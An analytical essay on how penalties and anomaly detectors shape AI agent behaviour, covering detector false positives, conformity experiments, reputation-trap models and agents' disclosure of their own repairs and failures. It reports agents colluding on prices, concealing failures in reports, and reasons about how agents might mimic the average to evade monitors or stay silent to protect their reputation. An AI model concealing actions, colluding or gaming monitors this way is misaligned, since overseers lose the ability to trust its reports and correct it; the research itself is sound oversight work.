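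Each problem also needs a matching version in which the same action would be wrong, for example because the folder is private and the project depends on the backups. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, uses pairs like this to measure both acting when the agent should hold back and holding back when it should act. Without the matching versions, researchers couldn't tell deterrence from a chilling effect, because an agent that had become better at recognising harmless backups would look the same as one that now avoided all backups.

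The experiment would also need a placebo, because mentioning wrongful removal might be enough to make a model cautious. Some agents would read the same text, with the same error rate, about a platform they don't work on. If they gave up as many repairs as the agents at risk, the alarming text would be causing the caution, not the risk of removal.

Other agents would learn about the risk from experience. Their notes from earlier rounds would show a correct repair followed by a ban, and the researchers would erase those notes for a comparison group. In a further condition, the researchers could follow the ban with a message asking the agent to reconsider its recent behaviour, since the merchants in Yang and colleagues' study barely reacted to a penalty without such a prompt.

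The wording of a penalty may also affect how agents respond. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a well-known study in which more parents arrived late at a daycare centre after it began to fine them for lateness, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Similarly, an agent might treat a "review fee" as a cost of doing repairs and a "violation penalty" of the same size as a reason to stop. Teo tried four names for the same fine and found no consistent difference, but those agents may not have known about the fines when they decided what to contribute.

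Researchers should record whether the agent fixes the leak and logs the change, asks the project's owner first, reports the leak without fixing it, ignores it, or fixes it and keeps the change out of the log. Asking first is a much milder form of caution than ignoring the leak, and it could be the better choice if the owner replies quickly.

The researchers would need about 300 runs at each of two risk levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct repairs from 80% to 70% between them. Five levels would take 1,500 runs per model, or more if repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way.

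## Does punishing agents that stand out make the others conform?

Under an anomaly-based sanction, the platform penalises an agent for behaving too differently from other agents, even if no one has accused it and it has broken no rule. An honest agent can protect itself by behaving like the others, which is a problem if they are wrong or if the agent has seen something they haven't.

### How a detector measures distance

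The platform describes each agent's behaviour with numbers, called features, such as how many files it deletes per day. It then works out what is typical and penalises any agent that differs from it by more than a chosen threshold. If agents delete 10 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a threshold of two standard deviations flags any agent that deletes more than 16 or fewer than 4.

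Detectors for networks of language-model agents usually compare text instead of counts. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines this vector with those of the agent's neighbours and of the whole group, and scores the agent by how little it resembles the others on average. It then cuts the highest-scoring agents off from the rest.

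Miao and colleagues train this detector without any examples of misconduct. They take vectors from honest agents, shift some of them in a random direction, and train the detector to tell the altered vectors from the originals. The detector can therefore respond to new attacks, but it learns to recognise how far a vector is from the honest ones rather than whether the agent is doing harm.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measure each agent's distance from the average of the discussion. In their tests, they always count the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. If a platform applied the same rule to a group with no attackers, it would isolate three honest agents. *DART* (2026), a reputation scheme for agents that share tasks, instead permanently quarantines any agent whose recent anomaly rate reaches a fixed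 limit of 0.65. Averaging over recent tasks protects an agent that does one unusual thing, but an agent whose job requires unusual behavior throughout could still be quarantined.

### How often detectors flag honest agents

The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer, and compares them with an average from runs known to be normal. Xu, Tan and colleagues tested it against the detector from *BlindGuard* on five sets of tasks, with some agents compromised by hidden instructions, false tool outputs or false memories.

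| Honest agents flagged | Agents act in rounds | Agents act independently |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' detector | 4–6% | 5–7% |
| Miao and colleagues' detector, as run by Xu and colleagues | 30–35% | 52–56% |

The second row comes from a competing team, and its results varied widely between runs. When agents acted independently, the detector in that row flagged a larger share of the honest agents than of the compromised ones.

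Xu and colleagues' detector catches about 95% of compromised agents and flags about 5% of honest ones. The earlier base-rate example used the same rates, and 72% of the flags fell on honest agents because only 20 agents in 1,000 were bad. Most flags in the detector's tests were correct, but up to 40% of the agents in those tests were compromised.

Other tests suggest that detection can be much harder. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, scores them by how often they rank a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one. The average score was 0.64 for the easiest type of action to detect, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Scores differed by up to 0.30 depending on which language model the agents used.

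These error rates may not apply to unusual honest agents. Xu and colleagues did test specialised roles in one set of tasks, where five agents divided up the work of answering a question, from identifying names to writing the final answer. The false positive rate was still 5% to 6%, but these roles were a standard part of the system, so having one did not make an agent unusual. Xu and colleagues report no test in which an honest agent correctly contradicts the others because it has better information.

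The closest evidence comes from a test in which the work changed. Xu and colleagues built their average from agents answering common-sense questions, then applied it to agents using software tools. The detector flagged every honest agent, and still did after the researchers added 100 normal examples of the new work to the original 100. The rate fell to 16% after 200 new examples and 7% after 300. Xu and colleagues say that starting again with only new examples would take 50 to 100 of them. That is practical when a platform takes on a new kind of task, but an agent that repairs a leaking backup job once can't supply 50 examples of normal repairs.

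Honest agents can also stand out because they run on a different model. Suppose 95 of 100 agents run on one model and make 10% of their edits outside their assigned files, on average. The other five run on another model and make 16%. Both groups are honest, and the standard deviation within each is 2 percentage points. Flagging every agent more than two standard deviations from the average of the whole population would flag about 5% of agents overall, but 68% of those on the less common model and 2% of the rest. Xu and colleagues recommend a separate average for each model, which would solve this problem, but they leave tests of mixed groups to future work.

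### How repeated cuts narrow what agents do

If a platform recalculates what is normal after each round of penalties, its standard can tighten without anyone deciding to make it stricter. Suppose the conduct of honest agents follows a normal distribution, and the platform removes every agent more than two standard deviations from the average. The first round removes 4.6% of the agents.

The remaining agents are less spread out. If the cut is at a distance *c* from the average, measured in original standard deviations, the new standard deviation is

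σ(*c*) = √[1 − 2*c*φ(*c*) / (2Φ(*c*) − 1)]

Here φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at *c*, and 2Φ(*c*) − 1 is the share of agents within *c* of the average. For *c* = 2, the result is 0.88. The next threshold is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so an agent at 1.9 passes the first check and fails the second without changing.

The third threshold is 1.64 and the fourth is 1.58. The thresholds settle near 1.45, with about 15% of the original conduct excluded. Each cut also flattens the remaining distribution, so eventually even the most unusual agents left are within two of the new, smaller standard deviations, and the process stops.

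A looser rule causes almost no narrowing. If the platform cuts at three standard deviations, the threshold settles at 2.95. But if it cuts below about 1.73 (the square root of 3), the threshold never settles, and repeated cuts eventually remove nearly all variety. A rule that always penalises the three most unusual agents doesn't settle either, because some agents are always the most unusual.

The outcome also depends on whether the platform removes the flagged agents or they stay and change.

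| What happens beyond the threshold | First threshold | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removes the agent | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.64 | Settles near 1.45 |
| The agent moves just inside the threshold | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.90 | Settles near 1.90 |
| The agent copies the average agent | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.55 | Keeps shrinking |

When agents change only as much as they must, the range narrows little, because they stay near the edge and keep the measured spread wide. The range narrows more when agents copy the average. After the tenth cut, more than 40% of these agents behave identically, and the threshold has fallen to 0.80.

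An agent can stop just inside the threshold only if it knows where the threshold is. If the platform tells it only that its conduct was anomalous, its safest response is to copy the average agent. A secret threshold is harder for bad agents to evade, but it could also make honest agents conform more than the platform intends.

Xu and colleagues' system directly shifts a flagged agent's activations towards the normal average, then has the model write its answer again, instead of isolating the agent. The shift is small just beyond the threshold and goes all the way to the average in the most extreme cases. This worked well against the attacks. On the tasks with five specialised roles, groups finished 96% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% under two systems that isolated suspects. Accuracy was also close to what the groups achieved without any attack, so mistaken corrections can't have done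 much damage there. But if an honest agent stands out because it is right and the others are wrong, the same correction would push it towards their mistake, although this would not be a chilling effect because the agent doesn't choose to conform.

A fixed threshold prevents the gradual tightening. If the platform keeps the original limit of 2.00, the first cut still removes 4.6% of agents, but later cuts remove nobody whose conduct stays the same. But a fixed standard becomes outdated, as it did when Xu and colleagues' agents moved to new work. A platform could avoid both problems by updating its standard using conduct it has checked in some other way, rather than the conduct of whichever agents survived the last cut.

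### Conformity without punishment

The calculation above depends on an assumption about how agents respond to penalties. Several experiments show that language-model agents tend to agree with one another or behave alike even when nobody threatens to punish them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a "hidden profile" experiment, a design that psychologists developed for studying human groups. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are each known to only one agent. The group can succeed only if agents mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

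Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5, its strongest model in the test, chose the right option about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups didn't fail because the decision was hard. The scores alone don't show whether agents failed to mention their facts or the others ignored them.

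The agent with the decisive fact differs from the others by design. If a platform penalised whichever agent disagreed most with the group, it would discourage that agent from sharing the fact the group needs.

Agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors. Both kinds of uniformity make a different agent stand out more.

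De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this response directly. They showed an agent the opinions of all the others in its group and asked which of two opinions it supported. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing and no penalty for disagreeing. After testing nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, they found that one formula fitted almost all the results:

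*P* = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

*P* is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion. The group's current position, *m*, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. The model's own preference is *h*, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a slight preference for the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports the second, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. A group that starts with that majority can keep it for a very long time, even though every agent slightly prefers the first opinion. If *h* were 0.3, the majority would eventually switch to the first opinion.

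De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of Gemma 3 27B could get trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. These were fairly small models that answered with little or no reasoning, and many of the questions had no correct answer. De Marzo and colleagues also report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, whereas Anthropic's strongest model was best at overcoming a misleading consensus. The two findings are compatible because following the majority is a reasonable way to choose when there is no evidence to weigh.

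A small minority can also mislead a group. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents discussed a question, and the attackers among them all argued for the same false answer. The share of honest agents who ended up privately giving that answer was 0.6% with no attacker, 44.8% with one, and 60.5% with three. With three attackers, about seven of the ten agents were on the wrong side, counting the attackers, so an honest agent that kept the right answer would have been in the minority.

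Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly found that majorities could override agents with relevant expertise, even when the moderator had at first disagreed with the majority.

None of these experiments measures a chilling effect, because none of them threatens an agent with a sanction for standing out. They show how agents behave before a platform introduces such a sanction. If a platform starts to penalise anomalies and later finds that its agents all act alike, they may have done so even without the penalties.

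De Marzo and colleagues' method could help separate the two. Researchers could estimate β for the same model with and without a warning that the platform penalises unusual agents. If the warning raised β from 1.2 to 2, for example, a group with a preference of 0.1 could become trapped on the wrong side, which could not happen at 1.2. If β stayed the same, the warning would not have made the agents follow the majority more closely.

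### When being unusual is evidence of misconduct

The best argument for anomaly detection is that a platform can't write a rule or collect examples for every possible attack. Miao and colleagues note that real attacks are rare and disguised, and that a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. *SentinelAgent* (2025), which proposes monitoring the whole network of interactions, adds that checks on individual inputs and outputs can miss harm that several agents cause together. If an agent that normally formats dates begins sending large encrypted files to an unknown server, a platform should be able to investigate without a specific rule against it.

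But an act's rarity alone is weak evidence of guilt. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the act is among bad agents than among honest ones. Two rare acts in a population of 20 bad agents and 980 honest ones illustrate this.

| Act | Bad agents that do it | Honest agents that do it | Chance that an agent doing it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies another project's access keys | 10 | 1 | 91% |
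| Switches off a backup job | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The second act is rarer than the first, but it is much weaker evidence because honest agents usually have a good reason for it. A detector that measures only distance from the group would treat it as more suspicious.

Rarity is therefore most informative when agents do the same work with the same information and tools, since honest agents then have few reasons to differ. It is also more informative when the platform's baseline comes from recent work of the same kind and the unusual feature is connected to harm. Rarity is poor evidence when an agent has a unique role, runs on an uncommon model, faces an emergency or knows something the others don't. The agent that finds the leaking backup job is in at least two of these situations.

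When most agents are misbehaving, flagging the unusual ones can single out the honest ones. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, and when Anthropic removed every direct channel of communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. An honest seller that undercut them would have been the one with the unusual price. A platform could detect this collusion by comparing the whole market with what competition should produce, but not by comparing each seller with the others.

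Anomaly detection is much safer for honest agents when a flag leads to an investigation instead of a penalty. *ProvAgent* (2026) uses language-model agents to investigate computer intrusions. The agent that reviews an alert is instructed to compare the suspect with similar cases, but not to treat a difference as proof. It may confirm the alert only if the unusual behaviour is itself suspicious.

A second check can remove many mistaken flags. In *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, a language model that reviewed the flags reduced the false positive rate by about 60% on average. In the base-rate example, the same reduction would cut mistaken flags from 49 to about 20, roughly equal to the 19 correct ones. But the reviewing model misclassified some deliberate manipulation as ordinary model errors, so a platform that relied on it would probably lose some correct flags too.

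For many flags, the most useful question is whether the agent had permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* treats permission as a matter of identity and policy, not behaviour. In the backup example, a reviewer would only need to confirm that the keys were exposed, no matter how much the agent's log differed from the other agents' logs.

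## Why would an honest agent avoid the right act because it looks bad?

An honest agent can lose trust because of an act even when no platform penalises it. If dishonest agents do the same thing more often than honest ones, anyone who sees the act has some reason to think worse of the agent and may stop relying on it. An agent that wants to stay useful may then avoid the act, even when it is the right one.

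### The honest mechanic

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, showed that this kind of caution can destroy all the value of an honest expert. In their example, a mechanic serves a long line of motorists, each of whom comes only once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants exactly what the motorist wants, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists know which repairs the mechanic has made before, but not whether the cars needed them.

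Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the motorist and the wrong one costs $300, and the honest mechanic counts these as personal gains and losses. A bad mechanic is right half the time by luck, so a visit to one costs the motorist $100 on average. If an honest mechanic always makes the right repair, a motorist should go only if the chance that the mechanic is bad is 50% or less.

If μ is the probability that the mechanic is bad, Bayes' rule gives the new probability after an engine replacement:

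μ′ = μ / [μ + ½(1 − μ)]

The ½ is there because an honest mechanic replaces only half of the engines. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Starting from 1%, they rise like this:

| Engines replaced in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the mechanic is bad | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% |

A single tune-up would bring the probability down to zero, because a bad mechanic never does one.

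Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced six engines in a row and the next car needs an engine too. Replacing it gains $100 today, but no motorist will come again. A tune-up loses $300 today, but it proves that the mechanic is honest, and every later visit is worth $100. The tune-up is $400 worse today, so the mechanic chooses it if future visits are worth more than $400 in total. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the general condition. If *u* is the gain from a right repair, *w* the loss from a wrong one and δ the weight the mechanic puts on the next visit relative to this one, the mechanic prefers the tune-up when δ is above (*u* + *w*) / (2*u* + *w*), which is 0.8 in this example.

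The next motorist can work out that after six engine replacements, even an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That costs the motorist $100 on average, the same as a visit to a bad mechanic, so the motorist stays away. The sixth replacement therefore ends the business, and an honest mechanic who has replaced five engines has the same reason to avoid replacing a sixth. The same reasoning applies at each earlier replacement, so even the first motorist stays away, although the mechanic is 99% likely to be honest.

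If everyone knew that the mechanic was honest, each visit would be worth $100 to the motorist and $100 to the mechanic. Both lose all of this, and the loss continues because nobody learns anything about a mechanic they don't hire. A motorist who comes only once also has no reason to take a risk so that later motorists can learn more.

The mechanic fails this motorist out of a wish to help later ones, not out of greed. An honest mechanic with only one motorist to serve would make the right repair.

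The countdown is a simplification, since a mechanic could do needless tune-ups only some of the time. If an honest mechanic replaces only half of the engines that need it, each replacement hurts his reputation more, because it multiplies the odds that he is bad by four instead of two. The countdown also assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved honest. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption, some motorists may hire the mechanic, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

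### When reputation does harm

Reputation usually gives people a reason to behave well, as it does for a restaurant that wants its customers to come back. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, explain why the mechanic's case is different. Customers can choose not to come, and those who stay away never see what the mechanic would have done. Every act that would make customers want to come might also be read as a sign of a bad type, and the mechanic can make that less likely by doing something worse for the customer. The same problem can arise with doctors and stockbrokers. It is much less common when effort rather than knowledge is hidden, because slacking usually makes good results rarer too.

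The result also requires that honest mechanics who ignore their reputation are rare. Ely and colleagues add this type, which always makes the right repair. In the example, if more than half of mechanics are of this type, a motorist can safely hire any mechanic even if all the others make useless repairs, so the other honest mechanics get hired too. But when both this type and bad mechanics are rare, this type must be vastly more common than the bad ones to make a difference.

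An honest mechanic can also gain trust by giving each motorist at least $100 along with the repair. The gift makes a visit worthwhile even if the mechanic only does tune-ups, and it proves that the mechanic is honest, because the bad mechanic in this model never gives one. Smaller gifts don't work. A real saboteur might be willing to pay, though, which would make the gift much weaker evidence of honesty.

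The most obvious remedy is to let later motorists see what each car needed, so that a justified replacement would not count against the mechanic. Ely and colleagues show that the problem remains unless this check is perfect. In their version, later motorists learn whether the car ran after the repair, but the mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong.

With a 5% error rate, a replacement that works multiplies the odds that the mechanic is bad by only 1.05, while one that fails multiplies them by 20. It would take 90 successful replacements in a row, instead of seven, to raise the probability that the mechanic is bad from 1% to over 50%. In theory the countdown still works when it starts from 90, but real motorists are unlikely to reason that many steps ahead. A good but imperfect check is therefore probably more useful in practice than the theorem implies.

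Ely and Välimäki found that the parties can avoid the loss when all of them have long-run interests. The owner of a large taxi fleet, for example, could accept a bad repair or two to learn whether a mechanic is honest, since the fleet would benefit for years. But *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting* finds that reputational incentives can still be far too strong in a lasting relationship when the agent only wants its principal to keep trying it out, whether or not it can produce anything of value.

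### True advice that a biased adviser would also give

An honest agent can also change what it says to avoid looking bad. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but doesn't want to seem soft on communism. In the paper's model, an adviser has imperfect information about which of two decisions is right. An unbiased adviser wants the best decision, while a biased one always wants the same decision, such as approving a project. After the decision, everyone learns which one was right, and the same adviser then advises on a second decision.

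Suppose the decision-maker is 80% sure that the adviser is unbiased, the adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and a biased adviser always recommends approval. If unbiased advisers report honestly, Morris's formulas give these probabilities that the adviser is unbiased:

| Recommendation | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 75% | 50% |
| Reject | 100% | 100% |

An adviser loses trust by correctly recommending approval and gains it by wrongly recommending rejection. An unbiased adviser may therefore recommend rejection even when the evidence favours approval, to have more influence next time. Like the mechanic, this adviser isn't acting out of vanity and only wants later decisions to be good.

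Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the first recommendation conveys no information. The lie doesn't earn trust either, because both types of adviser end up giving the same advice. But if the first decision matters enough, an unbiased adviser can tell the truth despite the risk to their reputation, so concern for reputation prevents honest advice mainly when the present decision is relatively unimportant.

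The problem disappears if the adviser can later prove what information it had. It can also disappear if equal numbers of advisers are biased towards approval and towards rejection, since neither recommendation is then suspicious in itself. This second result may not hold when there are more than two possible recommendations, because advisers then tend to move towards the middle. Ignoring the adviser's past is not clearly better for the decision-maker, because concern for reputation can make a biased adviser more truthful, and the record can help reveal who is biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from honest advisers who hold back.

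### Halting a shared service

Suppose dozens of projects store their customer records through one shared service. An agent on duty can restart a single component or halt the whole service. One night the service starts overwriting records with corrupted data, and a restart won't fix it. The agent should halt the service. But a saboteur would also halt it, and the project owners can see only that the service went down during this agent's shift.

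The rarer an emergency is, the more trust an honest agent loses by responding to it correctly. If honest agents halt the service in 2% of shifts and saboteurs in 40%, a halt multiplies the odds that the agent is a saboteur by 20, which raises a probability of 1% to 17%. The mechanic's justified repair only doubled the odds, because half of all cars needed a new engine.

The agent can recover from this damage if it keeps working. Each shift without a halt multiplies the odds by about 0.6, so six quiet shifts would roughly restore its reputation. But if the owners take away its permission to run the service, it has no more shifts in which to recover, and one bad event can matter for a very long time. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, describes a similar trap, in which few people will deal with someone who has a bad reputation, so good behaviour is unlikely to be noticed and is no longer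 worth the effort.

Suppose that halting the service would prevent 30 units of damage to the projects, and that the agent expects to prevent another 100 units in later shifts. If there is a 50% chance that the owners will withdraw its permission after a halt, halting reduces the damage it can expect to prevent later by 50 units. An agent that cares only about the projects would therefore restart a component and let the corruption continue. It would halt the service if that prevented 60 units of damage.

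In the earlier model, where sanctions and gains were fixed, an agent that valued other people's benefit was harder to deter from a useful act. Here, that concern can deter it, because the agent expects to do more good later if it keeps their trust. If the owners realise that the agent won't halt the service when they need it to, they have little reason to give it the power to do so.

### How well the model fits AI agents

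None of these papers is about AI agents, and the model fits some agents much better than others. It applies only if a record follows the agent from one job to the next, and the agent either knows about the record or was trained where it mattered. If many agents run on the same AI model, owners may also treat a halt by one as evidence about the others, so the suspicion could outlast the agent that caused it.

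Some operators could escape a bad record by deleting it or opening a new account, but this would not necessarily help honest agents. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023), the honest type never erases anything, while an opportunistic type can easily erase its actions. The opportunist sometimes behaves well to build a good record, but if it stays around long enough, its overall payoff is close to the lowest that others can force on it. A clean record is presumably worth less when bad actions may have been erased from it.

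An AI agent may be much better off than the mechanic because others can check afterwards whether its act was needed. As with the leaking backup job, a saved snapshot could show that the agent had to halt the service, and the agent would then lose little trust. The model fits better when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when the agent halts the service because of early signs of a fault and so prevents the damage that would have proved it right.

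The bad type in the model also makes only one kind of mistake. A mechanic who does a tune-up looks honest even if the car then breaks down, because bad mechanics never do tune-ups. Owners of a shared service might worry about negligent agents as well as saboteurs. An agent that let the corruption continue would then lose trust too, much as in Morris's case with two opposite biases, so it would have less reason to hold back.

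Finally, the agent has to value future trust. A sub-agent that exists for one shift has no later shifts to protect. If its instructions tell it to halt the service in an emergency, it resembles the mechanic who always makes the right repair, and owners can rely on it if they know it is this kind of agent. A long-running agent that must keep its permissions to reach its goal is much closer to Ely and Välimäki's mechanic. An operator who wants to keep the contract can also create the problem by telling an agent never to halt anything.

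People seem to be less cautious than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, varied whether short-term players could see a long-term player's past choices. Reputation seldom did harm, and when long-term players had to choose between their reputation and the other player's interests, they usually favored the other player. A model trained to help the user in front of it might do the same, whereas one trained to protect its long-term ratings might not. Researchers could test this by running the emergency twice with the same agents, telling them once that future project owners will see every halt and once that those owners will see none.

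## Do honest agents conceal more when disclosure can be punished?

An honest agent that does something suspicious-looking must still decide whether to tell anyone. The agent that switched off the leaking backup job could write a full account of the repair, or a note that mentions only the date format it was sent to correct. The full account would help the project, since someone may already have copied the keys. But it would also point a reviewer to deletions that might otherwise go unnoticed, and the reviewer might mistake them for sabotage.

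### When silence is safer

Let *q* be the probability that the platform mistakenly sanctions the agent if it discloses the repair. If the agent says nothing, someone notices the repair anyway with probability *n*, and the platform then sanctions the agent with probability *u*. The agent does better by disclosing if

*v* > (*q* − *nu*) × *s*

Here *s* is the size of the sanction and *v* is how much the agent values other people knowing about the repair. An unexplained deletion usually looks worse than an explained one, so *u* is probably higher than *q*. Silence can still be safer, because the reviewer may never look. In this example, *v* is 5 and *s* is 100.

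| Situation | *q* | *n* | *u* | Added risk from disclosing | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair fairly likely to be noticed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 2 points | 2 | Disclose |
| Repair unlikely to be noticed | 10% | 5% | 40% | 8 points | 8 | Conceal |
| Unlikely to be noticed, better reviewer | 4% | 5% | 40% | 2 points | 2 | Disclose |
| Repair very likely to be noticed | 10% | 50% | 40% | −10 points | −10 | Disclose |

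With the first reviewer, silence is safer than disclosure when the chance of being noticed is below 25%, so a harsher sanction makes concealment more attractive. Above 25%, a harsher sanction has the opposite effect because silence is riskier than disclosure.

If the project's rules require agents to log their repairs, an agent that hides a repair breaks those rules. A reviewer who finds the repair later will have a real violation to punish, even though the repair itself was permitted.

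### What counts as concealment

Agents sometimes leave things out for good reasons. A coding agent's summary doesn't list every file it opened, because readers don't want that much detail. A report on leaked keys shouldn't repeat them. An agent conceals something when, to lower its own risk, it leaves out what the reader needs and is entitled to know. To detect concealment, researchers could compare the same agent's reports with and without a penalty, since omissions made for brevity or privacy should be the same in both.

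An agent can also keep a secret without deceiving anyone. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had a confidential reason for preferring one option. Some made false claims, and 66 others misdirected without making a specific false claim. Another 28 showed no deception, mostly because they declined to explain their preference, even when pressed.

Apparent concealment may also be an honest error. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether agents were reluctant to blame their own company for a fault. In one setting, GPT agents correctly identified the source of the fault 13.4% of the time when it was their own company and 44.3% of the time when it was another. But the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for each agent's position in the chain. An agent at the point where the fault entered saw it in the incoming material, so it blamed whoever came before it in the chain.

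### How silence makes the evidence worse

Suppose 100 honest agents report unusual repairs each month, and ten saboteurs file similar but false reports. A reviewer's checks raise doubts about 20% of the honest reports and 80% of the false ones. The reviewer removes an agent only if there is at least a 40% chance that it is a saboteur.

| Honest agents that report | Honest reports in doubt | False reports in doubt | Chance that a doubtful report is false | Honest agents removed |
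|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 8 | 29% | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 8 | 44% | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 67% | 4 |

At first, reporting is safe. If half of the honest agents then go silent, perhaps after reading about a wrongful ban elsewhere, a doubtful report becomes more likely to be false, so the reviewer starts removing agents over such reports. Each honest agent that still reports now has a 20% chance of removal, which gives it a reason to go silent too. The agents' fear was unfounded on this platform at first, but their silence made reporting risky.

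When only 20 honest agents still report, mistaken removals fall to four. But each agent that reports still faces a 20% risk of being removed by mistake, and 80 repairs now go unreported.

The feedback occurs only if saboteurs can write plausible explanations. If they can't, a report is good evidence of innocence no matter how few agents file one. The feedback can also help the platform. When nearly all honest agents report, an unreported repair is probably sabotage, so an honest agent that stays silent is more likely to be punished and has more reason to keep reporting.

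Silence also deprives anomaly detectors of examples, because nobody can add hidden repairs to the record of normal conduct that a detector learns from.

### Reports by nurses and pilots

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Investigators looked for errors in eight units over six months, using patients' charts, ward visits and confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and detected more in units where staff gave their nurse manager's coaching higher ratings (a correlation of 0.74).

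Edmondson's explanation is that staff in those units were more willing to report errors. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in the charts. Interviews by a second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, also support this explanation. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse who had made a mistake in one of the more punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

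The study does not establish that punishment caused the silence. Edmondson could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected, and did not vary the penalties. Detected error rates were higher in units where staff disagreed that mistakes were "held against you", but the correlation (0.44) was not statistically significant. The nurses had also made real errors, while the agent with the backup job has only done something that looks like an error.

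American aviation tries to encourage reports by removing the penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems to NASA, which acts as a third party between them and the FAA, the aviation regulator. NASA removes identities before it analyses the reports, according to Angle of Attack, a flight-training site. The FAA set up the scheme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the industry were not sharing information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*.

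The FAA can waive the sanction for a violation if the pilot filed a report in time. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's guide, notes that the finding of a violation still stands, and that the waiver excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. The waiver reverses the usual incentive to stay silent, because reporting protects a pilot who qualifies from the sanction.

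The scheme shows that a regulator can collect reports without punishing the people who send them. It does not show how often pilots make errors, because pilots choose what to report and often file to obtain the waiver. The reports alone also cannot show how many pilots would have stayed silent without the waiver.

A similar waiver might not protect the agent with the backup job. The agent deleted the public copies on purpose, so a reviewer who mistook the repair for sabotage would treat the deletion as a deliberate violation and refuse the waiver.

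Disclosure can also backfire when people doubt it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human participants could punish others for using a language model. They punished those who reported little or no use more harshly than those whose use they could observe directly.

### How often AI agents report their own failures

AI agents often leave failures out of their reports even when no penalty is mentioned. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks they could not complete as instructed. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the share of answers that didn't mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. Guo and colleagues count a report as deceptive if it makes the task look more successful than it was, so some of these agents may have guessed an answer without recognising that the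 user needed to know it was a guess.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 newer models just after an error, usually one made by another model. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, finishing the task and, in some sets of tasks, telling the user about the error. Without help, the best model managed this in only 16% of runs. That figure doesn't show how often agents concealed errors, because a run also failed if the agent never noticed the error.

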